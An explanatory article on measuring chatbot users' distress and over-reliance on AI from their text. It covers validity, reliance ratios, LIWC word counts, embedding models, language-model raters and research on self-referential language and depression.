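# Measuring a user's mental state from text as a way to monitor over-reliance on AI

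## What over-reliance is and what a valid measure of it needs

Over-reliance on AI means accepting AI output that is wrong, or depending on an AI in a way that is compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. Companies that run chatbots hold a large amount of text typed by users, which may contain evidence of over-reliance. Software can score this text for signs of distress, certainty or mental effort. Such a score is a text-derived measure, meaning a number or label that software computes from a person's writing and that an analyst treats as a sign of the person's mental state.

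Suppose a user types, "I'm so stressed I can't think straight. Just tell me which job offer to take." To count this person as over-relying on AI, a monitor has to make four inferences.

1. From words to a score. A program turns the message into a number, for instance by counting "stressed" and "can't" as signs of distress.
2. From the score to a mental state. An analyst reads the high number as real distress, although the user may be exaggerating or pasting in a friend's message.
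3. From the mental state to over-reliance. The analyst supposes that a person this distressed will lean on the chatbot too much. Some distressed people ask a chatbot for advice and then ignore it.
4. From over-reliance to a rate. The verdicts on many users become a percentage that a developer or regulator can follow from month to month.

A mistake at any link carries over into later links. Some of the missing facts are also outside the conversation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinize chatbot answers, notes that transcripts show what people say next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. For example, the log of this chat would not show which job the user took.

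### Task and emotional over-reliance

Task over-reliance is following wrong AI advice or using wrong AI output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with security holes, despite knowing enough to have acted differently. It also mentions the lawyers who filed a court brief that cited six cases a language model had made up. In both examples, someone can check the output and find the error.

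Emotional over-reliance is compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing dependence on an AI for comfort and judgment. Ibrahim and colleagues call it "emotional overdependence" and use "overreliance" only for single failures of judgment. They treat dependence as a pattern over time in which a person repeatedly substitutes the AI for their own judgment or for other people. A person can show dependence without these single failures, or the failures without dependence. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), however, apply "overreliance" to the emotional form in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, and define it by observable patterns in conversation.

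The message about the job offers could reflect task over-reliance, emotional dependence, or neither. If the user accepts an offer that the chatbot recommended based on a wrong salary figure, that is task over-reliance. If the user has stopped making decisions without the chatbot, that is emotional dependence, even if all its advice was good.

### Why trust and heavy use are different things

Reliance is a behavior and trust is an attitude, and a person can have one without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who may distrust an advisor and still decide that following the advice is the best option, or trust the advisor in general and reject one recommendation.

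Trust affects reliance. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had doctors diagnose a series of 30 patients with help from a simulated AI, and asked after each case how much they trusted it. When their trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% otherwise. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. But even at high trust, the doctors rejected about three quarters of the wrong diagnoses, so a perfect measure of a doctor's trust would still be a poor guide to whether that doctor had just accepted an error.

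By contrast, the students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted the competence of AI systems, citing made-up facts and weak mathematics, but still relied on them heavily, partly because social barriers kept them from asking human experts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

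Frequency of use is also a poor proxy for over-reliance. The rating instructions in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations in which AI use may weaken people's control over their own lives, list what does not count as dependency. The list includes long and intensive conversations, heavy use for coding or research, and affectionate language toward the AI, so long as the person functions independently. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, the dependence that participants reported matched poorly with measures based on time spent.

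### Measuring task over-reliance when the right answer is known

In most experiments on task over-reliance, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. The experimenter knows the right answer. Schemmer and colleagues derive two ratios from this design, both using only the cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice.

*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's advice, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.

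*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of correct initial answers that the person keeps when the AI is wrong.

Each ratio runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal on both. Take an invented user who answers 100 yes-or-no questions:

| First answer | AI advice | Questions | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switches on 30, keeps own answer on 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Keeps own answer on 12, switches on 8 |
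| Right | Right | 30 | Keeps the shared answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the shared answer |

RAIR is 30/40, or 0.75, and RSR is 12/20, or 0.60. The user over-relied on the AI on 8 of those 20 questions, or 40%, by giving up a right answer to follow wrong advice.

An older method counts every final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, which adds the 10 questions in the last row and brings the total to 18 out of 30, or 60%. Schemmer and colleagues leave those 10 out because the user would have been wrong without the AI too, and nobody can tell whether the advice made any difference. Researchers have not agreed on which method to use. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each, so two studies can report different rates of over-reliance for identical behavior.

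The example also shows that a user can over-rely now and then and still use AI well overall. This user gets 72 answers right, compared with 50 for the user alone and 70 for the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI do better together than either does alone, as they do here.

Both ratios are necessary, because a person who rejects all advice scores a perfect 1 on self-reliance. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) makes this point about stress tests of AI users, where rejecting all advice looks good when the advice is wrong but loses the benefit when it is right. An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues suggests how easily one ratio can mislead. In it, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Those who saw the advice without any explanation had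 an RSR of 72% and an RAIR of 30%. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR to mean that people could often recognize wrong advice. But participants kept their first answer 72% of the time when the advice was wrong and 70% of the time when it was right, which suggests that they barely distinguished good advice from bad and mostly kept their first answer either way.

Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that making people commit to an answer first changes the task and may itself reduce over-reliance. Ordinary chatbot users do not write down an answer before they ask. The ratios also need enough suitable cases, and Liu reports them only for people who had at least one. As AI systems make fewer errors, cases where the user was right and the AI was wrong become rarer, so the self-reliance ratio takes longer to estimate.

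Ibrahim and colleagues give three reasons why the method is even harder to apply to chatbots. A conversation has no single moment of decision, since the user asks, revises and asks again, and the AI may have influenced the user early on by how it framed the problem. A long answer can be partly right, and the user may take one paragraph and discard the next. People also use the same system for programming, where tests can show what is correct, and for career advice, which has no verifiable right answer. In the laboratory, researchers can avoid some of these problems by planting known errors in the chatbot's answers, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did for *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. For real conversations, Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final version, and whether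 the user checks sources or asks follow-up questions.

### Why emotional over-reliance has no answer key

A user crosses the threshold for task over-reliance by accepting a wrong output. Nguyen and colleagues write that "emotional engagement offers no equivalent." Comfort from a chatbot is not factually correct or incorrect, and a cut-off based on intensity would require someone to decide how much comfort is too much.

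Researchers mostly use questionnaires to measure over-reliance. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomized study, asked participants to rate statements such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" from 1 to 5. A separate scale for problematic use asked about failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep and hiding the habit from family. The two scales overlap, but a person could score high on one and low on the other. Definitions of emotional dependence also vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it in terms of craving, submission and self-deception, which is closer to addiction than to a simple need for the chatbot to be available. Anyone who validates a text score against "emotional dependence" has to say which definition they mean.

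Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance in such areas by its outcome, meaning whether the person reached their goal and whether their well-being suffered. They note that the consequences of advice may take days or weeks to appear. Outcomes are also an imperfect measure because a sensible decision can turn out badly through bad luck, and someone who depends on a chatbot for every choice may do well for a long time.

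### Constructs, proxies and criteria

Distress, trust and emotional dependence are constructs, meaning qualities that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from signs. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this idea from the social sciences to computer science, where Jacobs and Wallach saw people confusing constructs with the data used to measure them. One of its examples is software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The construct was how much care a patient needed, while the software predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Those predictions may have been accurate, but patients with poorer access to care had cost less in the past than others with the same needs. In one model that researchers examined, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average.

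A distress score based on word counts is a proxy of the same kind. Its validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading it as a measure of the intended construct for a stated use. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree. A score might be good enough to compare the average mood of two large groups but useless for deciding whether one user needs help.

Before a measure can be valid, it must give similar results when what it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher with 26 years of experience whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability does not change that much in a year, so the ratings reflected something else. This check is harder to apply to distress because mood changes from day to day.

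### Agreement with a criterion

The most direct evidence of validity is agreement with a criterion, an independent measurement such as a questionnaire, a diagnosis or observed behavior. When the score and the criterion are both scales, researchers usually report a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the two rise together in a perfect straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at −1 one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. The square of *r* is the variance explained, the share of the differences among people on one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. An *r* of 0.3 therefore explains only 9% of the variance.

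*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment in which 208 people checked factual claims with an AI, reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust in the AI and following its advice, so trust accounts for 18% of the variance in advice-taking. This figure is weak evidence, though, because the paper also reports a negative correlation in each of its three experimental groups, and one of the signs is probably a mistake. Negative correlations within the groups can produce a positive one overall only if the groups' averages differ clearly, and the paper found no significant difference between groups in either trust or advice-taking.

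Many monitoring tools give a yes or no instead of a score on a scale, and these are usually evaluated by precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged users who are real cases, and recall is the share of real cases that the tool flags. If 50 of 1,000 users over-rely on AI, and a tool flags 80 users, including 40 of those 50, its precision is 40/80, or 50%, and its recall is 40/50, or 80%. A stricter threshold normally raises precision and lowers recall. Calculating either figure requires a trustworthy way of identifying the real cases, which is missing for emotional over-reliance.

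### Agreement, separation and stability across groups

A measure should also correlate strongly with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and only weakly with measures of different ones (discriminant validity). *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of tests of competent AI use, describes a study in which 514 German-speaking adults took a 51-item test of knowledge about AI. Their scores correlated at 0.58 with another knowledge test and at 0.04 with their ratings of their own AI literacy. The test appears to measure knowledge, and self-rated literacy is evidently a different construct, though both are called "AI literacy." Verí also treats trust, reliance and dependency as separate constructs that need separate instruments.

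Separation is a hard test for text scores to pass, because a program meant to detect distress may respond to any negative topic and score a calm person asking about cancer treatment as high as a frightened one. Agreement between measures can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a new measure with one that nobody has properly validated gives a false sense of security, because both may share the same flaw. For example, two distress programs built on similar word lists will agree with each other whether or not either detects distress.

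Finally, a score should mean the same thing in different groups of people. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large average, but errors that differ consistently between groups remain. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would still exaggerate the height difference between the sexes. Similarly, if younger users write "I'm dying" about a dull meeting and older users do not, a distress score will show a gap between them that comes from writing style. An overall correlation or precision figure can hide this, so a validation study has to report errors separately for each group.

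## How software turns a person's words into a score

Three kinds of software can score a message. A dictionary program counts the words that appear on a fixed list. An embedding method converts the message into a long row of numbers and predicts a questionnaire score from them. A language-model rater is a large language model that labels the message according to written instructions. This invented 20-word prompt shows how each one works:

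"My boss is mad about this bug. I'm not worried, but please just tell me how to kill the process."

A human reader would probably think the writer is in a hurry but fairly calm. The boss is the angry one, the writer denies being worried, and killing a process means stopping a computer program.

### Dictionary methods

A dictionary program uses a simple formula:

score = (listed words in the text ÷ all words in the text) × 100

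Suppose the list of negative-emotion words includes "mad", "worried" and "kill". Three of the prompt's 20 words match, so the prompt scores 15%, even though none of them describes a negative emotion the writer reports feeling.

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is the most widely used dictionary program in psychology. Its 2022 version contains over 100 dictionaries, each listing the words, word stems and emoticons that belong to one category, according to LIWC's *How It Works*. The categories are nested, so every anger word also counts as a negative-emotion word, and one word can belong to several categories ("celebrate" counts as both positive emotion and achievement). Some categories have a less obvious link to psychology. For example, the developers report that confident, high-status people use "you" more often than others do, and "me" less often.

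Van der Vegt, Mozes and colleagues (2020) documented each step of building such a word list in *The Grievance Dictionary*, which is meant for assessing threats of violence. They asked 21 threat-assessment experts what they look for in a text and condensed the answers into 22 categories, such as desperation and loneliness. Thirteen PhD students then suggested 1,951 words for these categories, and software expanded the list to 24,322 by adding synonyms and related words. Next, 2,318 online participants rated how well the words fit their categories, from 0 to 10. Keeping only words with an average rating of at least 7 gives a dictionary of 3,643 words, while a cutoff of 5 gives 7,588, so the same text can get quite different scores depending on the cutoff.

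Developers also check whether the words in a category belong together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For a category of *k* words it is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single words ÷ variance of the category total)

where the variances describe how much each word's share of the text differs from one text to another. If texts that contain one word of the category tend to contain the others as well, alpha approaches 1. If the words occur independently of each other, it is near 0. A high alpha does not show that the words reveal an emotion, though, because words about the same topic also tend to occur together.

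LIWC also has four summary scores, which it derives from the percentages in its other categories: analytical thinking, clout (confidence and status), authenticity and emotional tone. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text*, note that the precise calculations are unknown. An analyst can trace the 15% above to three words and see what went wrong, but cannot do the same for a low authenticity score. Sajadi and colleagues also reviewed 43 software-engineering papers that used LIWC and found that 26 did not formally evaluate it. Researchers in the field complained that it handles technical vocabulary badly. This is a concern for any tool that monitors chatbot use, since many people use chatbots for programming.

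Word counting typically fails when a word has more than one meaning or is negated. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Right Words*, took 1,000 Facebook posts that contained an emotion word from LIWC's 2007 lists. Three judges decided whether the word contributed to that emotion in its sentence, and by majority vote it did in 70% of cases. The standard was lenient, since "Happy New Year" counted as positive emotion. When the researchers classified a sample of about 100 errors, the largest group was words used in another sense (38), followed by negations such as "don't be afraid to fail" (16) and words used as another part of speech (15). A few errors came from word stems such as "numb*", which matched "number" in "thank you for his number".

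Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. In an earlier test on a breast cancer support forum, cited by Schwartz and colleagues, only 31% of the words that LIWC counted as signs of an emotion expressed that emotion. To reduce such errors, Schwartz and colleagues deleted the most ambiguous words from the lists, which raises precision but misses more real expressions of emotion.

### Why short messages defeat word counting

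LIWC's developers acknowledge that "mad" can express joy, as in "he's mad for her", but say that this is seldom a problem. They reason that a happy writer would normally use several positive words and few other angry ones, so the total would still be right. This argument works for long texts, but a 20-word prompt has few other words to offset the error.

Short texts would be a problem even if every word had only one meaning. Suppose that 5% of the words a person writes belong to some category, and treat each word as an independent draw. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score of one text and the person's true rate, is

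√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where *p* is the true rate and *n* the number of words. For 20 words this gives √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 20) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points, which is about as large as the rate itself.

| Words in the text | Expected matches | Standard error (percentage points) | Chance of no match at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 4.9 | 36% |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 0.6% |
| 500 | 25 | 1.0 | practically 0 |
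| 2,000 | 100 | 0.5 | practically 0 |

Each word in a 20-word prompt is worth 5 percentage points. With no change in mood, this person would score 0% on 36% of such prompts and 15% or more on about 8% of them. LIWC's developers advise some skepticism about texts with fewer than 25 to 50 words. The true error is probably larger than the error the formula gives, because words are not independent. A person who mentions a deadline once is likely to mention it again.

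A monitor could pool a user's messages, but it would take 100 prompts of 20 words each to reach 2,000 words. The score would then describe the weeks in which the person wrote them and reveal little about any one conversation. Pooling would not help with a programmer who often asks how to kill processes. The program counts "kill" as a negative-emotion word, so the programmer's score will stay high however much text is pooled.

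### Embedding methods

Embedding methods deal with double meanings by taking the surrounding words into account. They work in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, for example a row of 1,024 numbers. The numbers depend on the rest of the message.
2. The software averages these vectors into one vector for the whole message.
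3. A regression multiplies each of the 1,024 numbers by a weight and adds up the results to predict a questionnaire score.

*Language-based EMA assessments help understand problematic alcohol consumption* illustrates the first step with the word "alcohol", which gets a different vector in "I love alcohol" than in "I hate alcohol". In the invented prompt, the vector for "kill" reflects the nearby word "process", and the vector for "worried" reflects "not". Using context also makes predictions more accurate. In *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures*, predictions from written answers correlated at 0.74 with scores on a questionnaire about harmony in life, compared with 0.47 for an older method that ignores context.

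The weights in the third step come from people who have both written a text and filled in a questionnaire. Gu, Kjell and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, collected such data from 963 people. One of their questionnaires was the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about symptoms of depression and a total score from 0 to 27. An ordinary regression with 1,024 weights could reproduce the scores of 963 people almost perfectly by exploiting coincidences in their wording, and would then fail on anyone new. Gu and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which chooses the weights *b* that minimize

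Σ(actual score − predicted score)² + λ × Σb²

The second term penalizes large weights, so a chance correlation in the training data can't affect the score much. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers choose it by cross-validation. They train the model on part of the data with different values of λ and keep the value that gives the best predictions on the rest.

These models are best tested on people whose data were not used to train them. Gu and colleagues publicly registered their finished models, then tested them on 145 new participants recruited 41 months after the first group. The models' predictions correlated with the participants' questionnaire scores at 0.60 to 0.79.

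Such a model might predict a low PHQ-9 score, such as 6, for the invented prompt. But the regression returns a number for any text, even text unlike its training data. The participants had answered the question "Over the last 2 weeks, have you been depressed or not?", in one format by writing at least a paragraph. The programmer wasn't asked about depression, and a request for help with a bug may contain no information about it.

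In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* (Wiebel, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2026), some participants answered a question about suicidal thoughts with phrases such as "no, never", which mean little on their own. The model became more accurate when the researchers put the question in front of each answer before computing the vectors. A developer working with chatbot logs could add the earlier messages in the same way, but these seldom include a question about the user's state of mind.

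Short texts are less of a problem for embeddings than for word counts. Wiebel and colleagues compared their embedding model with one that used LIWC categories and a dictionary of suicide-related words. The embedding model did modestly better when both models had four answers from each person, and substantially better when they had only one, typically about 44 words long.

The penalty on large weights also pulls predictions toward the average. Wiebel and colleagues' model overestimated how much support people with low needs required and underestimated it for people with high needs. They found that rescaling the predictions largely corrects these errors. Without rescaling, a monitor that flags everyone above a fixed score would miss some of the people who are worst off.

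### What a trained model may learn instead

A regression uses whatever in the text predicts the training scores, which may be the topic rather than the writer's state of mind. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) analyzed 286,994 Reddit posts and found names of disorders in 71.9% of the anxiety posts, 104 times as often as in the other posts. A model could do well on these data just by detecting the word "anxiety".

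The study addressed this with a simpler model based on 13 features of sentiment, self-reference and text structure. It tested the model only on authors absent from the training data, so recognizing someone's style could not improve the results. Self-reference alone gave an F1 score of 87%. (F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.) The study concludes that the model mostly detects heightened attention to the self rather than keywords. That may be right, but people who ask a forum for support write about themselves whatever their mood, so self-reference could also indicate the type of post.

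The model may also be inferring the writer's background. Vocabulary and spelling give clues to age, education and sex, and average levels of depression differ between these groups. A model could use these clues to predict depression fairly well without detecting any change when one person's mood gets worse. To rule this out, researchers can compare the text model with one that uses only background facts. *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates* (2026) made this comparison over a long period and found that none of the language models it tested predicted later depressive symptoms from childhood essays better than six other variables did. In Wiebel and colleagues' study, by contrast, all the text models clearly outperformed one that used only demographics. Their participants were describing their current mental health, so the texts contained far more relevant information than a school essay. A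 work request to a chatbot is arguably closer to the essay. Demographic clues can also make a model less accurate for some groups, since the wording that signals depression varies between them, as *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) notes.

A score's meaning also depends on what the model was trained to predict. Gu and colleagues trained their models on participants' self-reports. Wiebel and colleagues used ratings by psychology students who had read the participants' answers. Their model's scores correlated at 0.87 with the students' ratings and at 0.82 with those of experienced psychotherapists, who had also seen questionnaires and ten weeks of further data. The differences between the students' and therapists' ratings were largely systematic, and the questionnaire scores that only the therapists had seen explained much of them. The students evidently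 could not learn from the text everything the therapists knew about the participants.

### Language-model raters

A language-model rater needs no training data from questionnaires. The researcher writes a definition of the construct, puts it in a prompt with the message, and asks the model for a label. Human coders check the labels by applying the same definition to a sample of the messages.

The result depends largely on how distress is defined. If the instruction is only "Does this message express distress?", a rater could reasonably answer yes to the invented prompt, because of the angry boss and the words "please just tell me". The answer would clearly be no under a stricter instruction that counted only fear, sadness or overwhelm that the writer reports as their own, and excluded feelings that the writer denies or attributes to others.

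Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested how well such raters do with 14 yes-or-no labeling tasks from political science. Thirteen language models and three human coders, who were the researchers themselves, labeled 100 texts per task with identical instructions. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

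Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between coders, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when a condition is rare. Suppose two coders each flag 5 of 100 messages as distressed, with only 2 in common. They agree on 94 messages, because most are obviously not distressed, but alpha is only 0.37.

All the models except the oldest agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. In the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and these models agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven tasks, the coders agreed with each other at only 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44. The human standard was not very high, since the coders had no training and did not discuss difficult cases. Agreement was lowest on "emotive rhetoric", the task closest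 to measuring emotion, where the coders' alpha was −0.02, no better than chance.

Better instructions can improve agreement considerably. For the task of judging whether a text deals with an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the definition and added explicit rules for what to include and exclude. Agreement among the humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached similar levels. Two of the smaller models got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them.

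### Sensitivity to prompt wording and model version

Changes to a prompt's wording or formatting can change the labels even when the definition stays the same. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an extreme case from older models, an experiment in which accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompts that differed only in details such as spacing and capital letters. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found an average gap of more than 10 points between the best and worst prompt, and larger models were less affected than small ones.

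Some ways of rewording a labeling prompt change the results more than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) rephrased one prompt in several ways while keeping its meaning. Restructuring the clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other versions, while using synonyms shifted them by about 3 points, which was not statistically significant. Even a 3-point shift would be large for a monitor that tracks something present in 5% of messages.

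The effect also depends on the text. Nakamura and colleagues found that small changes to the prompt affected most models significantly more on texts that human coders had disagreed about. Likewise, Liu (2026) compared prompts with the same meaning in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* and found that labels varied more in a task that required interpretation than in one based on factual knowledge. Judging distress from a short message requires a lot of interpretation, so distress labels are likely to be among the less stable.

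Changing the model causes similar problems. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among the 13 models as the chance that two randomly drawn labels for the same text differ. It was about 8% for texts on which the human coders were unanimous and about 25% for texts on which they were split. Some of the models were old and weak, so two recent ones would probably differ less. Still, if a developer replaces the model behind a monitor, the share of "distressed" messages may jump even though users have not changed. Embedding methods are more stable because a developer can keep a small model with fixed weights on its own computers, and it will always return the same score for the same text.

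Several precautions reduce the instability. Liu found that taking the majority label across several versions of a prompt made the results more reproducible. Before switching models, a developer can also score the same set of past messages with both the old model and the new one. For texts that remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. If 40 of 1,000 messages clearly express distress and another 60 might, the share is between 4% and 10%.

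### Agreement with coders and agreement with the writer

Nakamura and colleagues see no reason to assume that a human coder is right when a language model disagrees, because the text may be ambiguous. This is persuasive for questions about the text, such as whether a speech is about taxes. But distress is a fact about the writer, who may know whether they are distressed even when no reader can tell.

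In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how well outside readers identify a writer's emotions. They asked 123 social media users to submit 729 of their own posts and mark each with the emotions it expressed, from a list of 27, or as "neutral". Other people and five language models from 2024 then labeled the same posts. Measured against the writers' labels, the models had an average F1 score of 0.40. Human readers scored 0.32 when they shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 when they differed on at least two of these. The models' precision, averaged across emotions, was 0.38, so when a model named an emotion, the writer had usually not marked it. The models generally agreed with each other more than the human readers did, so a developer who judged them only by that agreement would have overestimated their accuracy.

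These scores would probably be higher with fewer categories, because 27 emotions are hard to tell apart in a short post, and newer models may do better. But the test was easier than monitoring, which requires judging what a user feels. Li and colleagues asked the writers which emotions they believed a post expressed, and some of the posts were up to a year old. The writers may have felt something different when they wrote them, and a user who hides their distress from a chatbot gives a rater even less evidence.

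## Distress: how well language reveals it

Readers often misjudge a writer's emotions, so a better test of a distress score is whether it agrees with writers' own reports of how they feel. In between-person studies, researchers check whether people who use more negative words than others also feel worse than others. They have also run within-person studies, which follow each person over time to see whether they feel worse than usual when they use more negative words than usual.

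A pattern that holds between people may not hold within one person over time. People who exercise a lot have lower average heart rates than people who don't, but everyone's heart rate rises during exercise. Similarly, a word could be more common among people prone to distress without becoming more common on their bad days. A monitor meant to identify vulnerable users needs between-person validity, while one meant to detect when a user's state gets worse needs within-person validity.

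### "I" words and depression

Frequent use of "I", "me" and "my" is one of the best-studied verbal signs of depression. The usual explanation is that depressed people focus more on themselves. Edwards and Holtzman (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use*, combined 21 correlations, many of them unpublished, from a total of 3,758 people. The overall correlation was 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.10 to 0.16. Published and unpublished results did not differ noticeably, so selective publication probably does not explain the link.

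The link between "I" words and depression is real but explains less than 2% of the variance. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's users are depressed, and a monitor flags the 10% who use "I" words most. If both measures follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.13 means that about 14% of the flagged users are depressed, compared with 10% of all users.

"I" words are also not specific to depression. Tackman and colleagues (2019), in *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language*, analyzed data on 4,754 people from six laboratories in the United States and Germany, following a plan registered in advance. They found a correlation of 0.10 between "I" words and depression (interval 0.07 to 0.13). This link was substantially weaker among people with similar negative emotionality, a general tendency to experience unpleasant emotions. The link between negative emotionality and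 "I" words did not weaken in this way when they compared people with similar levels of depression. They concluded that "I" words are better understood as a sign of proneness to distress in general.

Other traits have similar correlations with "I" words. *Notes from the Underground*, a research synthesis, reports correlations of 0.15 for neuroticism, 0.14 for rumination and 0.12 for vulnerable narcissism. This lack of specificity matters less for monitoring general distress than for diagnosis, because a monitor does not need to tell depression from anxiety. However, proneness to distress is fairly stable, so a score that reflects it would flag many of the same users every month, whether or not their lives had changed.

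The topic also matters. Tackman and colleagues found the link when people expressed personal matters, passing thoughts or their identity, but not when the subject was impersonal. In *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, people with more depressive symptoms wrote more negatively about bad memories but not about good ones, and "I" words followed a similar pattern. In *Linguistic markers for major depressive disorder*, Trifu, Nemeș and colleagues (2024) found no difference in "I" words between 62 Romanian patients and 43 healthy people, possibly because they had asked everyone to talk about something they enjoyed. In *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service*, "I" words were linked to psychiatric symptoms in young people's messages to a crisis counseling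 service, but these writers had contacted the service to talk about their problems.

Many chatbot prompts are impersonal, and their "I" words come from how people phrase requests. In the invented prompt about the software bug, "my", "I'm" and "me" make up 15% of the words, although the writer is fairly calm.

### Adding dictionary scores to newer models

A dictionary category with a weak correlation could still be useful if it contained information that other methods miss. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (Yeh, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five collections of recorded speech in English and Chinese, with 777 participants in total. Some participants talked to a virtual interviewer and others to a psychiatrist. Yeh and colleagues trained models to predict who met each collection's criterion for depression, using embeddings of the recordings and transcripts,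 and then added the LIWC categories.

The additional categories made almost no difference. The F1 score, averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups, rose by 0.002 with one set of embeddings (interval −0.004 to 0.008) and fell by 0.008 with another (interval −0.021 to 0.010).

Yeh and colleagues also replaced each participant's LIWC profile with someone else's. If the real profiles contained useful information about the participants, the models should have done worse after this swap. With the first set of embeddings, the real profiles did better than the swapped ones by 0.008 (interval 0.005 to 0.011). With the second set, they did worse by 0.001 (interval −0.019 to 0.021). Swapping the transcript embeddings in the same way lowered the score by 0.082 (interval 0.015 to 0.169), which suggests that this test can detect useful information.

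None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only five collections, the main test could not have produced a significant result however consistent the data were. The small size of the differences is better evidence than the lack of significance. The models also performed poorly. Those based on transcript embeddings had average F1 scores between 0.46 and 0.64 across collections, while tossing a coin would give about 0.5 or slightly less. Detecting depression was therefore difficult even with transcripts typically several hundred words long or more.

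The groups did differ in their use of the dictionary categories in the two English collections. Depressed participants used more "I" words, by 0.36 standard deviations in one collection (interval 0.04 to 0.68) and 0.32 in the other (interval 0.05 to 0.59). These differences correspond to correlations of about 0.16 and 0.14, close to Edwards and Holtzman's estimate. The gap was larger for anxiety words, at 0.64 and 0.60 standard deviations, or correlations of about 0.28 and 0.25. The Chinese collections did not show the same pattern.

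### Changes in one person's mood

Psychologists have often used LIWC scores to track changes in emotion, for example over the course of a day on Twitter, without checking them against what people said they felt. Sun and colleagues (2020), in *The Language of Well-Being*, compared the two among students at Washington University in St. Louis. The students wore a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every 9.5 minutes for about a week. Four times a day they also rated how much positive and negative emotion they had felt during a particular hour. Assistants transcribed what the students said, and the researchers matched each rating with the speech from the surrounding three hours. This gave 1,579 observations, averaging 177 words each, from 185 students.

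None of LIWC's emotion categories (positive emotion, negative emotion, anxiety, anger and sadness) was significantly related to changes in the students' ratings. The results for positive and negative emotion words stayed the same when Sun and colleagues varied the minimum amount of speech and other analysis choices. The study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a standardized effect of about 0.12, so it probably did not miss a strong relationship.

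Having few words per observation may be part of the reason. But Sun and colleagues also compared students with each other, using about 2,500 words per student on average, and again found no significant correlation between LIWC's emotion scores and self-reports. Word counts have little random error with that much text, so short texts cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison included at most 248 students, though, and could easily have missed a correlation as small as the one between "I" words and depression.

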